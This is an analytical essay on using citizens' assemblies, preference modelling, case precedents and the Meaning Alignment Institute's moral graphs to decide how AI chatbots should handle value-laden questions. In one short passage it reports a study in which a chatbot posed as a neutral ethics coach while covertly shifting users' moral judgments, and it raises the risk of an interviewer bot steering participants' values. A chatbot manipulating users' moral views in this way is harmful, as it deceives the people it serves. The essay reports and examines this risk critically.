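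A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or class of job, failed with 79% support. If all 29 people voted, 23 were in favor, one short of the 24 required. A rule that lets six people block what the other 23 want protects minorities, but it also favors leaving things as they are. Here it meant that the assembly gave no formal advice on one of the most contentious questions it discussed. The final report partly made up for this by listing proposals that received between 50% and 80% as having "broad support".

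Another dispute concerned the remit, the question on which the council wanted guidance. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators were dismissive when participants raised the environmental effects of data centers. The director of Civic Genius defends keeping the discussion to the remit in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026). Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. Like a minority statement, the appendix let dissenters put their views on record, although they objected to the question rather than to the majority's answer.

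According to the Herald's editorial, the council was expected to explain which proposals it would adopt and why. Jared Mead, one of the two councilmembers behind the assembly, said the council probably couldn't adopt all of them. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognized the assembly's work in July. This recognition doesn't commit the council to anything.

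### NICE's Citizens Council

Britain has a much longer record of how officials use such advice. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells the National Health Service which treatments are worth their cost. NICE thought its advisers were well qualified to make scientific judgments but had "no special legitimacy" to impose their own social values on patients and taxpayers. In 2002 it therefore set up a Citizens Council, a standing body of lay people who resembled the population of England and Wales. Members served for three years, and a third of them retired each year. The Council advised on values, while expert committees continued to judge individual drugs.

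Council meetings followed the format of a citizens' jury. In January 2008, NICE asked the Council whether NICE's committees should consider how severe a disease is. Later questions, which NICE lists with the Council's reports, concerned incentives for healthy behavior (2010), how to assess future costs and benefits (2011), social care (2013) and trade-offs between equity and efficiency (2014). These topics usually came up when a committee faced a value judgment in its ordinary work, according to *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016), a summary from iDSI, an international network that advises on health spending. NICE published each report for comment, and its board then discussed it.

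The board had the final say, and *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* lists the Council as one influence among many, along with government policy, research and the board members' own experience. Even so, the Council's advice had a clear route into decisions for several years. According to *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019), the Council helped develop 13 principles that NICE published in 2005 as *Social Value Judgements*. In the second edition, published in 2008, NICE told committees that all guidance should be in line with the principles. But they were broad and left committees plenty of freedom, so it would be difficult to show that the Council changed the decision on any particular drug.

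After 2008 the Council's influence faded. That year NICE rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer, which led to public and political protest. In 2009 it introduced special rules for treatments that extend the lives of terminally ill people. NICE normally accepts a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for each quality-adjusted life-year, or year of life in full health. The new rules in effect raised the limit to £50,000 for these treatments. Charlton says the origin of such rules is unclear, unlike that of the earlier principles.

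NICE went further for very rare diseases, where it came to accept between £100,000 and £300,000. It still maintained that it could not apply the "rule of rescue", the desire to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, whatever the cost. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (Charlton, 2021) argues that NICE's approach to rare diseases is nevertheless consistent with that rule, and that NICE has not fully set out any other justification. How much more to spend on a patient who is dying or has a very rare disease is the kind of value judgment on which NICE had said its experts had no special authority.

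According to the 2016 iDSI summary, NICE was using the Council's 2014 report to update *Social Value Judgements*, but no third edition appeared. In January 2020 NICE replaced the principles with a document less than half as long, and Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, found that it explains much more about procedure than about the grounds for decisions. The Council has not met since 2015. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* describes NICE Listens, a possible successor that NICE proposed in December 2020. It would consult informed members of the public "when needed", but NICE would still decide when to do so.

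The Council's history suggests that permanent status gives lay people little protection if the convener controls their agenda. NICE did not have to overrule the Council, because it could write new rules without consulting it and eventually stop calling meetings.

### Assemblies on frontier AI

Several people proposed much more ambitious assemblies in 2026. Public demand for AI regulation had grown, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how people might judge particular proposals.

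In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue for a global assembly on how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI models. They compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only when he doubts that the others will cooperate. A company or country might likewise accept a slower pace if it were sure its rivals would too.

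To get that assurance, the players need verification and a witness they all find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, which would help with verification. But the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so Landemore and Tang doubt that this will reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and states.

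If the assembly's credibility depends on its independence, the choice of witnesses matters even more than it did in Snohomish County, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies whose pace the assembly would set. It's unclear why Washington and Beijing would both trust the same assembly, though they might trust it more than they trust each other.

Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* presents a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance, and to ensure that everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI can inform those decisions. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The campaign seeks a permanent channel for public views and leaves the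 questions open, whereas Landemore and Tang have a particular decision in mind.

### Policy recommendations and a chatbot's answers

These assemblies recommend what governments and companies should do, not how a chatbot should answer the Christian girl. Snohomish County's disclosure rule would let her know that she was talking to a machine, and a global assembly might affect how soon she could use a more capable one. To guide a model's answer, a judgment has to specify what matters in the answer itself, in enough detail that two people applying it would write similar replies.

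A jury could produce judgments like that with a suitable charge. For example, jurors might read the girl's message and several possible replies, choose one and explain why. The British juries are the closest precedent because they voted on concrete scenarios and gave reasons for each vote. They also show the danger of asking only general questions. A jury that heard only about medicine might have recommended accuracy over explanation everywhere, but most of the British jurors rejected that priority for criminal justice.

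A jury can consider far fewer kinds of problems than users bring to a chatbot. The British jurors spent two of their five days on four scenarios. A developer would have to extend the jury's reasoning to situations that no juror considered, much as NICE's committees had to apply broad principles to particular drugs. When NICE wanted more consistent decisions, it filled the gaps with specific rules of its own, and a developer's staff could easily do the same.

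## Correcting individual moral judgments for ignorance and inconsistency

A jury can discuss only a few cases, but researchers can fit a statistical model to people's choices in some cases and use it to predict their choices in thousands of others. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have worked on such a design for about a decade, with kidney transplants as their main example. Participants answer questions alone and never meet, and the researchers then try to model what each person would say if informed, impartial and consistent.

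Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) set out the method in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. One of their examples is a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. A model of his earlier judgments, corrected for such influences, could warn him when his choice was out of character, but he would still make the decision.

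Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to do the same for the public, and call the result "artificial improved democracy". They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in 1972 that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. Researchers could measure the effect of ignorance by giving some participants more information than others and seeing how their judgments change. They could detect confusion by varying how many facts about each patient participants have to consider at once. Hiding features such as race would reduce bias. Philosophers call an imaginary person who makes no such mistakes an ideal observer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat this observer's disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong.

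### From survey answers to a matching algorithm

In a kidney exchange, patients who have willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets may tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used laypeople's judgments to break the ties.

The researchers began by asking 100 online workers to name four patient features that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health problems linked to behaviour 53 and 5, and other health problems 44 and 9. Far fewer people mentioned dependents (18 and 5) or criminal record (9 and 4), and the researchers kept only the top three features. The list partly reflects what came to mind. The instructions had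 used age as an example, and more people might have approved of considering criminal records if asked directly.

The researchers then gave each feature two possible values, which produced eight imaginary patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each pair. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, as many developers do for reward models. In their equivalent form of the model, the chance that a participant chooses one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores.

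| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
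| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For example, the model gives a probability of 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70%, that a participant would choose the second patient over the third.

The modified algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that achieve this number. Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because they had not asked participants whether saving two favoured patients was better than saving three others.

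They tested this in 20 simulations of a five-year exchange. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs overall, with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly that chance when the scores weren't used, but using them meant that the top-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones. Most of the effect fell on pairs with blood types that are hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made very little difference, so a patient whom participants only slightly preferred gained about as much as one they strongly preferred.

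This experiment left out features that few participants wanted to use, but otherwise corrected very little. Nobody told participants the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, for example. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever makes such judgments in a real exchange should be able to consult experts on questions like this, and they do not recommend using their weights in practice.

### What a correction does to a ranking

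Different people answered the two surveys, so the results can't show whether anyone's choices contradicted her own principles. Suppose instead that one participant answers both. She says that a criminal record should never affect who gets a kidney, but this formula fits her choices best:

score = 0.1 × life-years gained + 0.2 × years waited − 1.0 × serious past crimes

The numbers are invented, and the scores are on the logarithmic scale that reward models use. An analyst corrects her judgments by setting the weight on crime to zero.

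| Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited | Serious past crimes | Score from her choices | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| B | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Patient A moves from last place to first. The predicted chance that she would choose B over A falls from 67% to 43%.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the new ranking is closer to her values. She may be prejudiced against offenders and wish she weren't, in which case the correction is right. But perhaps she believed her principle only until she had to apply it to a murderer, and would now give it up. Or she may have assumed that people with convictions take worse care of a new kidney, in which case she needs evidence about whether they do.

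Removing a feature also may not remove its influence. For example, a model without data on race or wealth can still pick up some of their effect from postcodes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, then correcting any gap. The people doing this check would therefore need to know each patient's race, which they had hidden from participants.

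Some people have the opposite inconsistency, saying that a feature matters but giving it little weight in their choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) compared how important participants said each feature was with how much it affected their choices. The mismatch was larger among people who answered most consistently, because they relied on few features but said that others mattered too. To correct this, an analyst would have to add weight to the neglected features, but the choices don't show how much.

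### Answers that change between sessions

It is hard to infer a person's moral preferences from her choices if she chooses differently a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to allocate kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs of patients came up repeatedly, in shuffled order. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants whose data they analysed almost never changed their answers on the three easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, participants chose the patient they favoured more often 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people were consistent throughout.

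Those percentages make people look more consistent than they are. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, and each choice is independent, any two of their choices will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). People are similarly inconsistent on other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answers about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

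Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 for one pair. Their choices were also less stable when their fitted scores for the two patients were close. A Bradley-Terry model already allows for this, since it turns an 86% preference into a modest gap of about 1.8 on the logarithmic scale. But it can't distinguish someone who hardly minds which patient gets the kidney from someone who minds a great deal and feels torn. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team later let participants flip a coin instead of choosing, which should help identify people who see no important difference between the patients.

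Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person chose the same patient in about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used data from every session and so contained less noise. An artificial participant that followed fixed rules reached 89% across sessions, so more than half of the shortfall between 80% and 100% probably comes from fitting a model to about 60 choices.

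Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version with 404 people, who changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time on average. One type of model, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse over time.

The most stable participants came to rely more on whichever feature they considered most important. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers. But they may also have worked out what they cared about, which would be a reason to use the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and should also collect people's reasons.

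Instability probably matters less for a tie-breaker based on hundreds of people, because random changes partly cancel out. In Freedman and colleagues' ranking, even the closest neighbours have a predicted split of about 60 to 40. But in one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, one patient received just 52.9% of all choices, and an algorithm that uses only the order would favour that patient every time. Averaging across people does not help the surgeon, who wants a model of his own judgment.

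### Judging concrete cases

A developer can also store the judgments themselves instead of weights, in what researchers call a case repository. Experts or members of a community decide a set of concrete cases, and the model looks up the most similar ones for each new problem. For the Christian girl considering an abortion, these might include the case of a boy who wants to leave his family's religion, along with the reply that people thought best.

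In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a version based on legal precedent. Software retrieves the 15 past cases with the most similar text to the new case. A person or a language model marks which are true precedents, and these determine the decision. The tasks were deciding whether to remove comments in three Reddit communities and rating how toxic posts would seem to two demographic groups. In four of these five groups, precedents made people's decisions 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than written rules did, and language models' decisions 21 to 33 points more accurate. The improvement disappeared in those four groups when people saw the same cases but did not have to follow them.

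Written rules may do badly partly because people read them differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that different interpreters of one constitution agreed only 73% of the time. But accuracy in Chen and Zhang's trial meant matching the group's existing judgments. Their method makes new decisions consistent with old ones, so if a community has always removed one side's jokes and kept the other's, the method will continue that pattern. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that an AI trained on past cases could check whether a judge's ruling is a plausible extension of them. Such a check could catch a ruling that departs from past cases, but not one that repeats their mistakes.

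Some cases make poor precedents because the people judging them are unsure or divided. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separate these problems by asking each person for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. A wide range shows uncertainty, while ranges that overlap less than chance would predict show disagreement. Someone who doesn't know the girl's age might give a wide range to a reply that tells her to talk to her parents. Two people who are each certain about the reply might give it narrow ranges at opposite ends of the scale.

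The researchers tested a different remedy for each problem. Participants rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. Adding context, such as the message a comment was replying to, reduced individual uncertainty by 21% for the most ambiguous word pairs and 26% for the most ambiguous comments. To reduce disagreement, small groups discussed disputed items and wrote guidelines for later raters. This cut disagreement by 22% for the most disputed word pairs and 11% for the most disputed comments. These figures cover only the top tenth of items, about five per task, and extreme scores tend to fall somewhat when measured again, even without a remedy.

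When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, disagreement rose by 2% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, perhaps because people who had been unsure could now take sides. The increases are small, and neither task involved a moral dilemma, but the results are a reason to doubt that informed people will always agree.

### Errors and values

All of these corrections require someone to decide what counts as an error. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to take that standard from the participants. Most people admit that moral judgments shouldn't depend on ignorance, confusion or bias, and criticize others whose judgments do. The vast majority of their participants also agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, but they were divided over criminal records, mental health and dependents. If a participant sincerely thinks that people on government assistance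 should wait longer, the researchers will classify his opinion as a bias, even though from his point of view he has only been outvoted.

Confusion is no easier to identify. If a participant gives a feature more weight when she sees nine facts about each patient than when she sees three, the extra facts may have overwhelmed her, or they may have changed what the feature means. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that it is hard to tell which. The same problem could arise with the girl's question. Suppose a participant says a chatbot should treat users of all religions alike, but wants it to suggest a pastor to her and not to an atheist. An analyst who records religion as a single feature will see a contradiction and may remove it, but the participant may mean that everyone should get advice that fits their own beliefs.

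Ignorance looks like the clearest kind of error, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that a 1976 study confirmed Marshall's prediction about the death penalty. But someone has to choose which facts people see. A report on wrongful convictions and a report on murder victims could both be accurate and still move readers in opposite directions. Conveners of deliberative polls face the same problem when they write a briefing.

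Defenders can reply that researchers should make only corrections the participant accepts. They could show the woman in the kidney example that crime affected her choices, then ask whether she would rather change the choices or the principle. This fits Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's stated aim of helping people apply their own standards. They say, for instance, that new information improves a judgment if it is relevant and the participant sees it as relevant. Giubilini and Savulescu, in *The artificial moral advisor*, similarly propose an AI ideal observer that takes account of the user's principles, and argue that it would respect and even enhance the user's autonomy.

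This is a good reply to the worry that analysts will replace people's values with their own, provided that researchers ask participants which corrections they accept. If researchers only predict the answers, they are again making the decision themselves. Asking need not take many questions, because one answer about criminal records can settle thousands of predicted choices. But a participant's answer might depend on the wording or change by the next session, so researchers should probably ask more than once.

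The restriction also limits what correction can achieve. A man who knowingly favours patients of his own religion, even after learning all the facts, has made no mistake by his own standards. Overruling him requires someone else's judgment, which could be that of an expert, a majority or, in a moral graph, other participants who say which values are wiser.

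## How a moral graph is built

Klingefjord and colleagues designed a procedure called moral graph elicitation. Each participant talks to a chatbot about what matters in a difficult situation, then reads short stories about people who move from one value to another and says whether those people became wiser. The result is a moral graph, a network of values with arrows pointing from less wise values to wiser ones. A language model can use the graph to look up which value to act on in a particular context.

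### Values as criteria of choice

Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. This differs from how people often use the word "value", which is for an abstraction such as freedom or a position such as being pro-life. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend will want one that is open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects what she cares about in the friendship.

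The researchers identify such criteria by asking what a person pays attention to when choosing, and they call each criterion an attentional policy. A policy is constitutive if the person thinks attending to it is part of living well, not only a means to something else. A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card records one value as a title, a short summary and a list of policies.

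Under this definition, honesty is several values. One person who cares about honesty attends to the limits of her evidence and the difference between fact and speculation. Another thinks about how listeners might misinterpret him, and a third notices whether she can fully endorse what she is saying. All three might tick "honesty" on a survey, but each would get a different card.

To explain how values fit together, Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" by combining ideas from Taylor and another philosopher, Ruth Chang. Taylor thought that a new value can correct an error or omission in an old one, so that someone who adopts it has learned something. Chang described more comprehensive values, which show how to balance others, such as when to put honesty before tact. In the combined definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once she learns to choose by A,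 she no longer needs to choose by B there. This might be because A clarified what was really important about B, or because A balanced B with other important values.

This definition requires comparing only two values at a time, so nobody has to agree on an ultimate moral principle. But it describes when a person considers a value wiser, and people can be wrong about that. A cult recruit, for example, may sincerely believe that the cult's teachings clarified everything she used to care about. Other people are therefore asked to judge whether a change was a gain in wisdom.

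### From a slogan to a values card

The convener first chooses scenarios in which it is unclear how a model should respond. In the 2023 trial, participants could pick the Christian girl's question about abortion, a question from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons the January 6 rioters used. A language model also writes short descriptions of what is morally important in a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". These descriptions serve as the contexts in which one value can be wiser than another.

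A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People usually answer with a goal, a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot can ask what the participant attends to when she makes choices based on the value she named, or what good thing a rule is meant to protect. If she can't answer, it can ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for doing so. Once it has a list of policies, the chatbot checks that they matter to her for their own sake. Another prompt turns the list into a card, which she can edit until she is satisfied.

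One participant answered the abortion question by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul, and that "You would be committing murder". A language model rated this the most ideological of all the answers to that question. The chatbot then asked her about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She replied that she had once thought she was pregnant in college, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what she attended to in such moments, she mentioned how other people would feel, how scared she had been, and that she had not fully considered the outcome. She added that the Bible helps her if she remembers to look to it for guidance.

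The chatbot then produced a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. Its four policies covered situations where those beliefs guide a decision, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. The participant approved, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. She refused again, so it asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot accepted the card.

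Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a substantial reduction in ideology, and the card does leave out the accusation of murder. It also leaves out her fear and her concern for other people, which might have been more useful to a girl in the same position. Her condition about Christians is missing too. The chatbot's reassurance is hard to reconcile with the interview's purpose of collecting values for a shared graph.

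Edelman and Klingefjord's research group, the Meaning Alignment Institute, anticipated this kind of problem before the trial. Its description of the design, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, warns that the chatbot might "lead the witness" towards cards that don't represent her position, or even give her false values that suit whoever runs the system. In a later study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), other researchers told a chatbot to present itself as a neutral ethics coach while subtly changing how users rated an immoral act, in a conversation of about five minutes. The moral graph's interviewer has no such instructions, so the study is evidence that chatbots can influence moral judgments, but not that this one did. An outside group could check for such influence by comparing transcripts with cards.

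### Merging duplicate cards

Two people may express the same value in different words, so the software keeps a pool of accepted cards and merges duplicates. When an interview produces a new card, the software searches the pool for cards with similar policies, ignoring titles and summaries. A language model then checks whether any of these cards records the same value.

Two cards can be merged only if someone following either list would pay attention to exactly the same things, and each author would feel that the other card fully captured what she cared about. The cards also need roughly the same level of detail, and both authors would have to regard any remaining difference in their policies as an oversight. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the accepted card and says how well it represents her. Otherwise, her own card joins the pool. A participant may therefore approve a card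 from someone else's interview without having seen the one from her own.

### Stories and arrows

Participants read stories because, if they only compared two cards, they might choose the one they liked better. A language model writes the stories in stages. It first groups cards that could be more or less wise versions of each other. It then works out what two of them have in common, what someone might learn by moving from one to the other, and how each policy on the old card would change.

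One published story describes a move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" when motivation is an issue. According to the model's reasoning, both values are really about achievement and personal growth, and curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. In the story, the narrator is exhausted from sticking to routines. A conversation with a friend about astronomy then leads to hours of research that require no discipline.

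Some changes in values are only shifts in focus. For example, participants did not think that either fostering a healthy family environment or igniting curiosity was wiser than the other. Someone who moved from one to the other would have decided that something different mattered, without learning anything about what she valued before.

The software shows each participant three stories on subjects close to her own card and asks whether the person in each story became wiser. She can answer yes, no or not sure. If a majority agrees that the person did, the software adds an arrow to the graph from the old value to the new one.

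The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the trial, gives a stricter rule with four possible answers: the person became wiser, became less wise, moved to an unrelated or parallel concern, or the participant is unsure. The researchers discard an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. They also discard it if the answers have high entropy, which is a measure of how evenly people spread across the options:

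entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of participants who gave each answer. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if the four answers are equally common. If 52% think the person became wiser and 16% give each of the other answers, a bare-majority rule would create the arrow, but the entropy is 1.76, so the stricter rule would probably reject it. If 80% answered "wiser" and 20% were unsure, the entropy would be 0.72. Anyone repeating the procedure has to choose the cut-off. In the trial, 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and the researchers eliminated only two because people disagreed about the direction.

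The stories may explain some of this agreement. The model writes each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a good writer could probably do the same for the opposite change. A narrator might, for example, drift from one enthusiasm to the next until discipline helps her finish something. Showing people a story for each direction would be a better test. Klingefjord and colleagues call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway participants, and suggest replacing the generated stories with users' own accounts of how their values changed. They also concede that the stories can't guarantee that participants understand "wiser" in the intended sense.

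### Ranking values with PageRank

To determine which value a model should use in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links between them. In a moral graph, arrows take the place of links, so a value scores high if many arrows point to it, especially arrows from values that score high themselves.

Here is an invented graph for the girl's question, with four values:

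- P: help her follow the rules of her church
- Q: help her trust her intuition
- R: help her work out why she feels torn
- S: help her find someone who has faced the same choice

Participants judge R wiser than both P and Q, and S wiser than R, so the arrows run from P to R, from Q to R and from R to S.

Now picture a reader who starts on a random card. At each step she has an 85% chance of following an arrow to a wiser value and a 15% chance of jumping to a card at random. When she reaches S, which has no arrow leading away from it, she always jumps at random. A value's score is the share of her time that she spends on it in the long run. The 85% is the damping factor, d. If there are N values, and L(u) is the number of arrows leaving value u, then

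score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/L(u)

The sum covers every value u that has an arrow to v. S counts as pointing to all four values equally.

| Value | Arrows received | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.15/4 + 0.85 × 0.412/4 | 0.125 |
| Q | 0 | 0.15/4 + 0.85 × 0.412/4 | 0.125 |
| R | 2 | 0.125 + 0.85 × (0.125 + 0.125) | 0.338 |
| S | 1 | 0.125 + 0.85 × 0.338 | 0.412 |

S wins even though only one arrow points to it and two point to R, because R passes most of the weight it receives from P and Q on to S. If the researchers only counted arrows, R would win.

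To defend counting chains of judgments, the Meaning Alignment Institute gives an example in which Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same about Carla's. Since Alice considers Betty wise on this subject, it seems reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the method to filling a unique job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of holding a vote. An unusual value could therefore win even if few people would have thought of it themselves.

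The argument is weaker for the trial than for Alice because the trial's participants judged stories about other people's cards. Those who preferred S to R might not include anyone who wrote R. The argument from Alice's trust in Betty then doesn't apply, and the ranking depends on transitivity, the assumption that if R is wiser than P and S is wiser than R, then S is wiser than P. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say it seems to hold for at least one step. But it could fail in the invented graph. A devout participant might accept R over P because the girl's faith is part of why she feels torn, and still reject S if the person she finds is an atheist.

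A single arrow can also decide the result. If a few voters changed their minds and the arrow from R to S disappeared, R's score would rise to 0.474 and S's would fall to 0.175, level with P and Q. With a damping factor of 0.5, R and S tie, and with any lower one R wins, so the convener's choice of this technical setting can determine which value the model uses. The institute's original design included a similar setting for how far to follow chains of judgments beyond the values people had voted for directly. The institute describes this as a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy.

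PageRank can rank a value above others that participants considered wiser. Suppose they judge both S and a fifth value, T, wiser than R. R's weight then splits between S and T, so each scores 0.239, while R comes first with 0.300. The convener could prevent this by choosing only among values with no outgoing arrows, but this would give each arrow even more influence.

### The case against averaging and bridging

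Klingefjord and colleagues reject three simpler methods because they ignore context and moral learning. These are voting on the cards, averaging similar values, and bridging, which favors items approved across groups that usually disagree. A value that suits someone with a family of twelve may not suit a single person in a city, and an average loses track of which value works where. People's values also improve as they face new situations, and the researchers argue that averaging or bridging would pick "the fat middle of wisdom" rather than its forward edge.

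The Meaning Alignment Institute prefers a process like Wikipedia's, in which a large group works on one shared object and ultimately approves of it. The institute describes the graph as a bridging result without a bridging formula, because arrows depend on low overall disagreement and not on special credit for agreement between parties.

The graph still depends partly on majority opinion, because participants decide each arrow by majority or near-consensus, although they vote on comparisons between values instead of on the values themselves. A minority's insight can spread only if other people recognize it when they read about it. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects that they often will, and gives the example of a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, whose way of advising patients would strike others as wiser than their own. This is plausible for tact, but less so for a value that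 most people find offensive, even if later generations come to share it.

### Cycles and unresolved conflicts

Klingefjord and colleagues expect most conflicts to disappear before the values are ranked. Some are between slogans rather than the values behind them, and others arise because people have different contexts in mind. In others, both sides agree that a third value is wiser than either of theirs. If a conflict remains, the researchers leave out the arrow so that the graph contains no recommendation between the two values, leaving the choice to the model. But if PageRank then ranks the values anyway, omitting the arrow can favor one of them. In the invented graph, dropping the disputed arrow between R and S would make R the winner.

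Sometimes the arrows form a cycle, in which participants judge Y wiser than X, Z wiser than Y, and X wiser than Z. The Meaning Alignment Institute interprets cycles as signs of a power struggle, where groups vote to protect their interests instead of asking what is wise. It proposes removing the arrows involved and settling the question another way. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest a vote, or separate models for different users. They found one small cycle in their trial and ignored its arrows.

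However, cycles are an unreliable sign of such struggles. Suppose a third of participants rank three values X, Y, Z from least to most wise, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Each arrow in the resulting cycle has the support of two-thirds of participants, even though everyone is sincere. Conversely, if a group with 60% of the votes always backs its own value over a minority's, a bare majority rule produces a single arrow and no cycle. The stricter rule would discard that arrow because a substantial minority would reverse it. The choice between these rules is probably more important than the search for cycles for anyone worried about majorities overriding minorities.

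### Full-stack alignment

The Meaning Alignment Institute announced a wider research program in July 2025, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) set out the argument for it that December. The paper starts from the premise that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm society if the operator has bad incentives. For example, a user may want meaningful connection, but a social media platform measures this as daily active users, and investors see only quarterly revenue. Full-stack alignment means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

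Edelman and colleagues think the usual ways of representing values are too thin for this. A list of preferences records what someone chose but not why, so it can't distinguish a habit they value from an addiction. Written principles have no fixed structure to guide their interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which they compare to a grammar. These models specify what form a value takes and how one value can improve on another, but leave open which values people should hold. The moral graph is their main worked example, since the card format limits what counts as a value and the arrows record improvements.

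Other parts of the program are more speculative. Consumers might hire AI intermediaries that pay companies based on how much those companies help customers flourish. AI representatives with a model of the public's values might negotiate limits on an infrastructure project faster than any poll could. Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and ask whether moral graphs can work for larger, more diverse populations.

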